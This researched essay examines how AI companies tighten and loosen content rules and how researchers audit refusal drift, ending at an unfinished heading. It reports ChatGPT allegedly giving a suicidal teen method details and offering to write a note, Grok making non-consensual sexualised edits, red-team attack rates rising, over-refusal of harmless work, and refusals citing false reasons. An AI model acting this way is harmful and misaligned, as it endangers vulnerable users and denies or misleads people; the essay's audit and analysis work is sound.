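Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 and amended their complaint on 22 October to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its self-harm rule to keep users talking. They say that ChatGPT originally had to refuse any discussion of suicide, that OpenAI removed this requirement in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, and that it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement", as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*. The amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

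The published texts only partly support this. The 2022 passage covers users who "request certain kinds of inappropriate content". Someone who writes that they want to die is not obviously requesting content that promotes self-harm, so the passage may never have required ChatGPT to refuse that conversation. Elsewhere in the complaint, Edelson PC states that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources".

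The date of the first change is uncertain too. In the May 2024 draft, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though it had based parts of the draft on existing training documents. It published the draft five days before GPT-4o's launch, too late to have shaped much of that model's training. If practice did change, it probably changed earlier. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. It published that account on the day the Raines sued, so it had an interest in presenting its record well.

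The February 2025 change mostly affected where the rule on self-harm appeared. OpenAI removed self-harm from the list of disallowed content, but another section banned encouraging or enabling it at the "platform" level, which neither users nor developers could override. Edelson told Ostrovsky that this ban and the instruction to keep talking contradict each other, but OpenAI ranked that instruction lower, so under the Model Spec the ban takes priority in any conflict. A model may still fail to learn that ranking in training.

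The Raines point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and that the number of his messages about self-harm grew tenfold. This is weak evidence about the effect of the February revision, because his condition was getting worse over the same months and the family alleges that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January, before OpenAI changed the text.

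The case is stronger on enforcement. If the transcripts in the complaint are accurate, ChatGPT gave Adam technical information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and offered to draft a suicide note. Every version of the rule forbade this. Edelson PC cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions, in which the model scored 100% on single questions but 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". If a company tests a strict rule mainly on single questions, its actual threshold can be much looser than it believes.

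We can't tell from the wording what motivated OpenAI. A supportive reply that keeps a suicidal person talking could help the user, raise the company's usage figures, or both. Edelson's main evidence for a commercial motive is that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o's release to beat Google, cutting months of safety testing to a week. A rushed release would explain poor testing better than it explains a sentence about not quitting the conversation. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they can't yet prove. Internal documents could strengthen this part of the case considerably.

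### OpenAI's defence and the state of the suit

OpenAI didn't respond to Ostrovsky's questions about the amended complaint. In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, it denied causing Adam's death. It argued that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the count is right, those referrals suggest that the model followed one half of the rule while breaking the other, but they don't explain why the wording changed.

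On 3 February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate the suit with eleven other cases about ChatGPT, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the petition and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until the court system assigned a judge to handle them together. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by late July, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last years. The families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

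### The clinical case against flat refusal

If the Raines' account of the 2022 rule is right, ChatGPT once met any mention of suicide with something like "I can't answer that". There are good reasons not to go back to such a rule. None of the thirteen studies reviewed in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) recorded a significant rise in suicidal thoughts among the people researchers had asked, which is evidence against the old worry that talking about suicide puts the idea into people's heads. A flat refusal may also feel like another rejection to someone who has just disclosed something difficult, and it ends the conversation before the assistant can suggest someone else to talk to.

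In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would have found help elsewhere after a refusal, but nobody knows how many.

But this evidence doesn't fully support OpenAI's wording. The studies that Dazzi and colleagues reviewed tested whether asking about suicide does harm, which is very different from a teenager spending hours a day with software that can't see him or call anyone. The clinical argument supports a warm first reply and a referral, but it gives little support to a rule that the assistant should never end the conversation, especially when its safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer. Crisis line workers can also stay with a caller, but they have training,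 a supervisor and a way to send help.

OpenAI has since tried to address the weakness without dropping the rule. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company automatically passes the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The Model Spec did not describe this change, which is at the system layer.

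### Looser rules for images and adult content

OpenAI loosened other rules while those on self-harm were getting stricter. When it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it began to allow many pictures that its earlier tools had blocked. Users could now depict public figures who had not opted out, and could show hateful symbols such as swastikas in educational or neutral contexts. OpenAI also stopped treating requests to change someone's racial features or weight in a picture as inherently offensive.

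Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained in a post that week that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. She mainly argued that staff at an AI company can easily imagine how people might misuse a new capability, but struggle to imagine the small everyday benefits that a ban would prevent. This is a fair description of the two errors, since a wrongly refused picture leaves no victim for anyone to write about. But Jang published no figures for either error, so readers can't tell from her argument whether OpenAI had set the new threshold in the right place.

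OpenAI limited the revision by keeping stricter rules for pictures of children and adding a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style. The new refusal protected a group that was already suing AI companies over copyright.

OpenAI promised an adult-content mode that would loosen ChatGPT's threshold, but the plan stalled. On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for the many users without such problems. This was seven weeks after the Raines sued and eight days before they accused OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety.

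OpenAI delayed the new mode from December to early 2026 while it worked on estimating users' ages, then postponed it again in March 2026 without setting a new date. Altman had justified the change on the principle that a company should treat adults as adults. That principle hadn't changed by March, but mistaking a 15-year-old for an adult had become more damaging for a company defending itself against lawsuits over teenagers.

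### Limits after mass shootings

Pressure on OpenAI grew after victims of a mass shooting, as well as ChatGPT users, sued the company. On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven families sued in April, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that another thirty people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed complaints on 2 September. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company. Many of their claims resembled those that states had just settled with Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

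On 30 October OpenAI announced two new limits. ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no sign of violent intent. It will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. The second limit applies "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*), so it covers criminologists and novelists, and it includes details available elsewhere online. OpenAI chose this fixed rule even though it had reorganised its Model Spec that same month to rely more on the model's judgement.

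OpenAI's approach to violence also departs from its approach to suicide. In 2025 the company had forbidden ChatGPT to end a conversation with a suicidal user. When a chat suggests that someone is fixated on seriously harming others, however, ChatGPT will be able to end it automatically, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The difference makes some sense, because a suicidal user is the person most at risk, while a user fixated on violence mainly endangers other people. But someone planning an attack may also be suicidal, in which case the two instructions conflict.

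The limits don't address the families' central complaint, which was that OpenAI knew about a dangerous user and kept quiet. Its referrals to law enforcement are more relevant. OpenAI reported more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 and promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027. Without earlier figures, it's hard to tell whether that is an increase.

OpenAI has been less accommodating in court. It asked a Florida judge to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argued that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no legal duty to alert anyone. A company can consistently tighten a product while denying liability for it, so OpenAI's legal arguments are a poor guide to how it will set its thresholds.

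### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, went further than OpenAI. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. In papers attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order, her law firms call the case the first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company in the United States. By late 2025 they represented five more families.

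Character.AI first added warnings and a separate model for teenagers. Then, on 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. The company attributed the decision to news reports, questions from regulators and feedback from safety experts. It kept other features open to minors, such as making videos and stories with characters.

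This threshold is unusual because it depends on who is asking, whatever the request. A 17-year-old who wants to practise Spanish with a character gets the same refusal as one in crisis. The rule is also easy to check and doesn't depend on how well the model behaves late in a long conversation, when OpenAI's safeguards were weakest. Such a blunt rule was easier for Character.AI to adopt partly because, by its own account, minors made up less than a tenth of its users. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues instead that keeping teenagers away from AI until they turn 18 would leave them less prepared to use it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in that view, since today's teenagers are its future subscribers.

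### Grok's sexualised images

The response to xAI's assistant, Grok, came much faster. Around New Year 2026, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the results as public replies. xAI had made permissiveness a selling point, and had launched an image tool with a "spicy" mode the previous summer.

X's first response, on 9 January, was to restrict the Grok account's image generation to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images but did not change the threshold for those who paid, and the British government called the restriction insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January. Two days later X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing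 for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would block people from generating such images in places where the images are illegal.

The second part resembles X's rule on pronouns, which applied only where local law required it. Enforcement was also incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement and found that it still often produced sexualised pictures of people, even when the reporters said the subjects had not consented. Grok had mostly stopped posting such pictures in public replies, so the change worked best where outsiders could see the results.

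### Victims, complaints and timing

All four tightenings followed harm to identifiable people, but the delay varied widely.

| Case | Start of the pressure | Tightening | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's image edits | Outcry in early January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| ChatGPT's self-harm rule | Raine suit, 26 August 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 2 months |
| ChatGPT's limits on weapons and attacks | Tumbler Ridge suits, April 2026 | 30 October 2026 | 6 months |
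| Character.AI's under-18 rule | Setzer suit, October 2024 | 29 October 2025 | 12 months |

Visibility explains the order better than the severity of the harm does, since the fastest response was the only one that didn't follow a death. Anyone on X could see Grok's pictures, and governments could act on them without waiting for a court. The conversations in the other cases were private until a family found them or a company disclosed them. This fits the expectation that private conversations shield assistants from sudden outcries. It also suggests that lawsuits can draw public attention to private harms, as news photographs do to public ones, though more slowly.

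Each of these cases involved a specific harm that the company could not describe as hypothetical. The victims didn't need to be publicly named, since regulators acted against X before most of the women in the pictures were publicly known. Like the platform reversals, these are famous cases, so they can't show how often a death leads to no change.

OpenAI loosened its rules after a different kind of pressure, which came from users' complaints. Jang and Altman both described users who wanted something harmless and couldn't get it, though neither cited a particular person. In a separate account of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the document has changed "as we learn more about user preferences and needs". Only OpenAI can count these complaints, so outsiders have to rely on its account of how strong they were. The postponed adult mode suggests that users' complaints have less influence when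 the two kinds of pressure conflict. The image rules faced no such opposition in March 2025, and OpenAI changed them in a single launch.

### Sorting users by age

A company under pressure from both sides can try to satisfy both by setting a stricter threshold for teenagers and a looser one for adults. OpenAI prepared for this in 2025 by adding a "system" level of rules to its Model Spec. It later added principles for users under 18, and the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a separate ChatGPT for Teens to users aged 13 to 17. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that the company's age prediction still has limits.

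Those limits matter because OpenAI mostly estimates age from signals such as behaviour. A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 belong to teenagers. Its system correctly identifies 90% of the teenagers but misclassifies 5% of the adults as teenagers, so 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults get the teen rules, while 10,000 teenagers get the adult rules. If the company adjusts the system to classify more users as teenagers, so that it identifies 97% of the teenagers but misclassifies 15% of the adults, the number of teenagers under adult rules falls to 3,000, but the number of adults under teen rules rises to 135,000.

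Sorting by age therefore keeps the trade-off between the two errors but moves part of it from judging requests to judging people. Adults can correct a mistake by proving their age to Persona, the verification company that OpenAI uses, though some will object to handing over documents to ask a question. OpenAI can require proof from everyone who wants erotica, which would keep out teenagers whom the system overlooks. It can't require proof for ordinary conversation without driving users away, so the 10,000 overlooked teenagers would talk to the adult version.

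Setting different rules for teens and adults works best when a request is risky because of the user's age, as with erotica. It helps much less with suicide, because relatives of both adults and children have sued OpenAI. A stricter teen mode would not have changed ChatGPT's answers to those adults, and looser rules for adults would apply to them too. OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem with mass violence, where it applied its limits on answers about past attacks to everyone.

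## Repeated audits of deployed assistants

The changes to ChatGPT, Grok and Character.AI became public because a company announced them or someone sued. Researchers can look for unannounced changes by sending an assistant the same requests at intervals and counting how many it handles differently.

### A measure of drift

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating AI systems in use, define drift as the probability that a request drawn from a fixed set gets a different outcome from two successive versions of a system:

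*D* = Pr[*g*₁(*x*) ≠ *g*₂(*x*)]

Here *x* is the request, and *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) are the outcomes, such as an answer or a refusal, from the first and second versions. An auditor estimates *D* as the share of test requests whose outcome changed.

Drift can reveal changes that a refusal rate does not show. Suppose the first version refuses 40 of 1,000 requests, and the second answers 30 of those 40 but refuses 30 others. The refusal rate is 4% both times, but 60 outcomes have changed, so drift is 6%. Drift does not distinguish loosening from tightening, so the auditor should also report the 30 loosenings and the 30 tightenings separately. It also misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge.

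Some apparent drift is noise, because assistants generate text partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests from 2023 in which the same version of a model gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated a question. Borderline requests are the noisiest. If a model refuses a request with probability *p* each time, two runs will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is about 2% when *p* is 0.99 but 50% when *p* is 0.5, even if the company has changed nothing. An auditor can measure the noise by sending each request several times on the same day.

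### AI Watchman

Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that repeats such a test automatically. They took 401 topics from those researched by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that Chinese websites heavily censor. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these 421 topics and used the same version of each page throughout, so later edits couldn't affect the results.

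In the summer of 2025, the system sent each page to the models about every two weeks with the instruction "repeat after me". It counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat". The last column of this table gives the share of pages that a model repeated in some rounds and refused in others.

| Model | Refusal rate, all pages | Refusal rate, topics sensitive in China | Pages with mixed outcomes |
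|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.99% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 0.10% |

DeepSeek was by far the strictest on Chinese topics and the most consistent, with mixed outcomes on only seven pages in English and three in Chinese. This fits the expectation that a threshold set by Chinese law will stay the same as long as the government wants it, although a few months is a short test. GPT-5 had less time to change than GPT-4.1 because OpenAI released it only in August.

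Most of the fall in the refusal rate, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5, may mean only that GPT-5 copies out long texts more readily. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason for 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the two rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. The overall fall seems to confirm OpenAI's earlier statement that GPT-5 would refuse fewer requests, but the rates for other refusals are nearly the same.

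However, the reason given in a refusal may not be the real one. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, calling it very long and "sensitive", but it repeated a longer article in more than 380 cases in the data. If GPT-4.1 often cited length when the subject was the real obstacle, then GPT-5's threshold was looser than GPT-4.1's after all.

### Two unannounced jumps

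Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. OpenAI announced none of these changes.

Each topic has only about ten pages, so the Israel jump amounts to roughly four more refused pages. GPT-5's abortion jump came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". To check whether chance could explain the rise on abortion, Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

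- It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times.
- It refused "Abortion" 88 times, and the other 12 times it failed to repeat the text without openly refusing.
- It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds.
- It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page that served as a control.

The result for "Anti-abortion movements" is the best evidence that something had changed. If GPT-4.1 had been refusing that page 75% of the time all along, the chance of it repeating the page in three earlier rounds would have been 0.25³, or about 1.6%. But the researchers had no set of 100 runs from August for comparison, so they couldn't measure the size of the change. The reruns also didn't cover the Israel pages or GPT-5.

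Both jumps coincided with news events. Negotiators were discussing a ceasefire in Gaza in late August, and on 3 September Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private individuals to sue distributors of abortion medication. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure, but say they can only speculate.

Timing is the only evidence for that explanation, and it is weak. Israel and abortion are in the news most weeks, so a jump on either topic will nearly always coincide with a news event. With 421 topics monitored, some jumps will also occur by chance. If each topic had a 1% chance of a random jump in a given round, about four would jump per round on average.

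The details are also inconclusive. GPT-5's refusals on Israel did not rise, and a company worried about criticism would probably change its newer model as well as its older one. On abortion, GPT-5 objected to "detailed medical instructions or dosages". That could reflect a general safeguard against medical harm, but a bill about abortion medication might also make a company cautious about dosages.

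AI Watchman's task is also artificial, since few people ask an assistant to recite an encyclopaedia article. A model that won't recite the article "Medical abortion" might still answer a patient's question about the procedure. AI Watchman is therefore better for detecting changes than for finding out what users encounter.

More repetition would help but is expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that testing DeepSeek and both OpenAI models weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300. Sending every page 100 times would raise that to more than $1 million. It is much cheaper to rerun only the pages whose outcome changes, plus a few controls, as they did for abortion.

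### From one model generation to the next

Other researchers have compared models that came out a year or more apart. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 requests to four models that accept both images and text, and later to those models' successors. Professional testers had designed the requests to provoke harmful answers. Human raters judged how harmful each reply was without knowing which model had written it.

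| Earlier model | Later model | Successful attacks, earlier | Successful attacks, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful answers more often and refused outright less often. For GPT, the whole increase came from requests that included images, where the attack success rate rose from 9% to 27%. On text-only requests, it fell from 30% to 26%.

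The two phases used different panels, of 17 and then 12 raters. A harsher second panel could have inflated the later figures, but that would not explain why two families got worse while two improved. The size of the increases is less certain, because the first-phase rates for GPT-4o and Claude are much lower in the paper's text than in its table.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) found that newer models were generally safer. They had 72 models control a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The rank correlation between release date and the rate of ethical violations was -0.61, where -1 would mean that every newer model had a lower rate than every older one. The correlation was weaker, at -0.40, among proprietary models, which include GPT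 and Claude.

The two studies tested different skills. Nakao and Takemoto's instructions were mostly plain orders, whereas Ford and colleagues' testers used role play, distracting text and other tricks. A developer can train a model to refuse open requests for harm more reliably and still leave it easier to trick. Nakao and Takemoto also tested each model only once, so they could identify a trend across releases but couldn't detect changes to a model after its release.

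Some of the improvement may also have come from stricter thresholds. Among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions, with a correlation of -0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless instructions. The full set of 72 models showed no such relationship, which suggests that different developers' models vary in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as in how strict they are.

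In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and harmful prompts to look for stability within model families. In one test, Llama-2-7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6%. Harmful answers stayed below 0.12% across the Llama generations. The Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a developer's approach to safety training matters more than the size of its models.

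The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The study covered only a few generations of each family, and the differences between families were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for harmful answers). Nakao and Takemoto found that family explained almost none of the differences among their open-weight models once they accounted for size and release date. That analysis included only four families, so its result is tentative too.

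### Short-term swings and long-term stability

Families could be as stable as Al Hasan and Biswas believe and still show the jumps reported in AI Watchman. Four more refused pages on Israel are a large change for someone interested in that topic, but they raise GPT-4.1's refusal rate across all 3,121 pages by only 0.13 percentage points. An auditor who reported only the overall rate once a year would miss the jump.

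Different parts of the system could produce the two patterns. A developer may reuse much of its safety training from one generation to the next, which would keep the general level of caution similar. It can also change a classifier or system prompt in a day and affect only a single topic. Neither study tested this explanation. Al Hasan and Biswas studied model files that stay the same after release, so their results are little evidence about unannounced changes to models that a company runs on its own servers.

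Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the overall level of refusals can also change sharply within a model family when a company relies on separate classifiers. Two benchmarks made up of harmless tasks recorded refusals by Anthropic's models while testing something else. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict how software and other environments would respond to an action. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hid logic puzzles in stacks of fictional documents.

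| Model | Refused in Saban and colleagues' test, of 1,632 | Blocked in Eisner's test, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 (64%) | 176 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 (41%) | At most 9 (2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 (80%) | 206 (34%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 (41%) | 585 (98%) |

Opus became more permissive in both tests. Refusals fell by about half in one test but nearly tripled in the other between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anyone who ran only one test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other kind of task.

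Saban and colleagues attribute nearly all the refusals in their test to Anthropic's cyberattack safeguards, which can also block harmless work. Wording matters too. In Eisner's test, Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in formal notation but accepted many in prose. Anthropic may also have adjusted its classifiers between the two tests. Neither test was an audit of thresholds, and each examined each model at only one point in time, so they can't separate these explanations.

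### Partial answers and warnings

An assistant's refusal rate can fall without its threshold loosening, because a company can replace refusals with safe completions. Suppose an old model fully answers 70 of 100 requests and refuses the other 30. The new model fully answers the same 70, gives safe completions to 20 and refuses 10. The refusal rate falls from 30% to 10%, but the threshold for a full answer hasn't changed.

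Drift depends on the same choice of categories. In this example, it is 20% if the auditor separates refusals from all other responses, and zero if the auditor separates full answers from all other responses. Both figures are useful, because 20 people now get some help where they used to get none. Some of that help could be harmful, so the auditor still has to read the partial answers.

AI Watchman's refusal counts depend on how a reply is worded. When GPT-5 replied that it couldn't repeat the page "Ethnic stereotype" word for word and then summarised it, the system counted the reply as a refusal. It would not have counted the same summary without the opening apology. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5. They also found that models sometimes agreed to repeat a text and then stopped partway through.

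In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on Taiwan in English. In April, it produced a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Measuring the refusal rate by searching for refusal phrases would make this change look like a loosening, although the user still didn't get the page and could now mistake the Chinese government's position for Wikipedia's text.

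Warnings can also change without affecting the refusal rate. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools and libraries, and 200 comparable books. The models refused only 30 of 40,800 requests, but their answers about the challenged books contained warnings 8 to 15 percentage points more often than their answers about the comparable books. If a company doubled those warnings under pressure from parents, or dropped them under pressure from free-speech groups, an auditor who counted only refusals would miss the change.

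### Matching a model to its safety tests

Even an auditor who finds a real change usually can't tell what caused it, because a refusal rate combines classifier blocks with the model's own refusals, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Results can also differ between the web and the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web but gave the claim a score every time through the API. A few releases later, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a score on the web too.

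Companies' published safety tests are little help in tracing such changes. For their Silent Updates Scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall used the public records of nine model providers to answer 29 questions about versions, changelogs and safety tests. Seven providers publish numerical safety results, but none of the nine lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one the company tested.

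OpenAI published detailed safety results for GPT-5 under the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI's report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem by naming a fixed version in its report on Claude Opus 4.7. But outsiders still have to trust that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name match the ones Anthropic tested.

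A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's behaviour drifted under an identifier that Anthropic documents as unchanging. In June the model used its extended reasoning in 59% of runs, and in a later configuration it did so in every run. The study concerned moral judgments, not refusals, but a change in how much a model reasons could affect both.

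Abraham and Bucknall found one feasible remedy already in use. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. An auditor who records the code can later confirm that the files are identical. The scorecard is limited because one person did the scoring, although a co-author then checked the evidence, and because the scores cover only what companies disclose publicly.

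Contracts are another obstacle. Six of the nine providers have terms that either ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use so broadly that they might cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models under a restriction on competitive use, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a university. But an independent auditor who wants to test the same model every two weeks for years needs the company's continued permission.

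## Commitments that companies made to bind themselves

A company can shut out an auditor, but some companies have tried to limit their own future choices by creating oversight bodies or rules. Meta, for example, pays independent experts who can overrule its moderators, and OpenAI says it holds back models that fail its safety tests.

Because of the commitment problem, the best evidence about such arrangements is what the company did when keeping them would have meant losing money, political favour or control. An arrangement that managers can end alone lasts only as long as they want it to, whereas one that someone outside management can enforce may survive a change of mind or of owner.

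### Twitter's council and Meta's fact-checkers

Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in February 2016 with more than 40 outside organisations, and by 2022 it had about 100 members. The members advised Twitter on subjects such as harassment, child abuse and suicide, but the company never had to follow their advice. Three members resigned on 8 December 2022, six weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, because they thought users were becoming less safe. Four days later Twitter dissolved the Council by email, shortly before a scheduled meeting, and the members had no way to contest the decision.

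On 28 October 2022, the day after he bought Twitter, Musk also promised that a new content moderation council would convene before the company made any major content decision or reinstated any account. Three weeks later he reinstated Donald Trump after a poll of users, and the council never met.

Meta's fact-checking programme lasted much longer, running in the United States from December 2016 to April 2025. Meta paid outside organisations to rate the accuracy of posts, then labelled and demoted the ones they rated false. The fact-checkers controlled the ratings, but Meta controlled the penalties and the contracts, and its managers could end the programme alone. They kept it through years of complaints from conservatives, presumably because it was useful in dealing with governments and the press. Once the incoming administration objected to fact-checking, the programme became a liability.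 Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme, and the fact-checkers had no power to prevent that.

### What the Oversight Board can enforce

In 2019, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, and it added $150 million in 2022. Under the Board's charter, Meta can't dismiss members for their decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Its policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta has to answer them publicly, normally within 60 days.

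In June 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ruled that Facebook should not have left up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. The ruling was binding, and Meta removed the video. The recommendation was not, and that August Meta declined to suspend him. Suspending a head of government would have had far greater consequences for Meta than deleting one video.

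In its most famous ruling, in May 2021, the Board upheld Trump's suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not allow an indefinite one, and it gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Within a month, Facebook set the suspension at two years. The Board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but the Board cannot make the company hand over evidence. In the Trump case, Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including some about how its own feed had spread Trump's posts.

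The Oversight Board counted more than 300 recommendations in its first five years, and reported that Meta had carried out, or was carrying out, about three-quarters of them. Some led to lasting improvements, such as Meta telling users which rule they had broken. But a company can accept many easy recommendations while refusing the few that would require it to give something up.

In February 2023 Meta's Oversight Board announced that it would take more cases and decide urgent ones within days. Axios saw this partly as a sign of Meta's growing willingness to hand difficult decisions to outsiders. But Meta did not hand over its most important decision of the following years, to loosen its hate-speech rules in January 2025. The Board's role began after Meta announced the change. The Board at first welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking, though its co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt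 expressed concern about the effect on transgender people.

The Board responded formally on 23 April 2025. In a group of decisions, it criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and recommended that the company assess their effects on human rights. On the same day it ordered Meta to remove three posts about the British riots of 2024. The Board could make Meta delete those posts, but it could only ask the company to study a policy that applied to billions of users, and Meta's new text stayed in force.

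Meta can also weaken the Board's binding power without disobeying the Board, by changing its own rules. The Board considers international human rights standards but decides cases largely under Meta's rules, so when Meta deletes a prohibition, the Board loses one ground for ordering a removal. The Board has therefore been a durable check on Meta's mistakes in applying its threshold, though it only weakly constrains where Meta sets that threshold.

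### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

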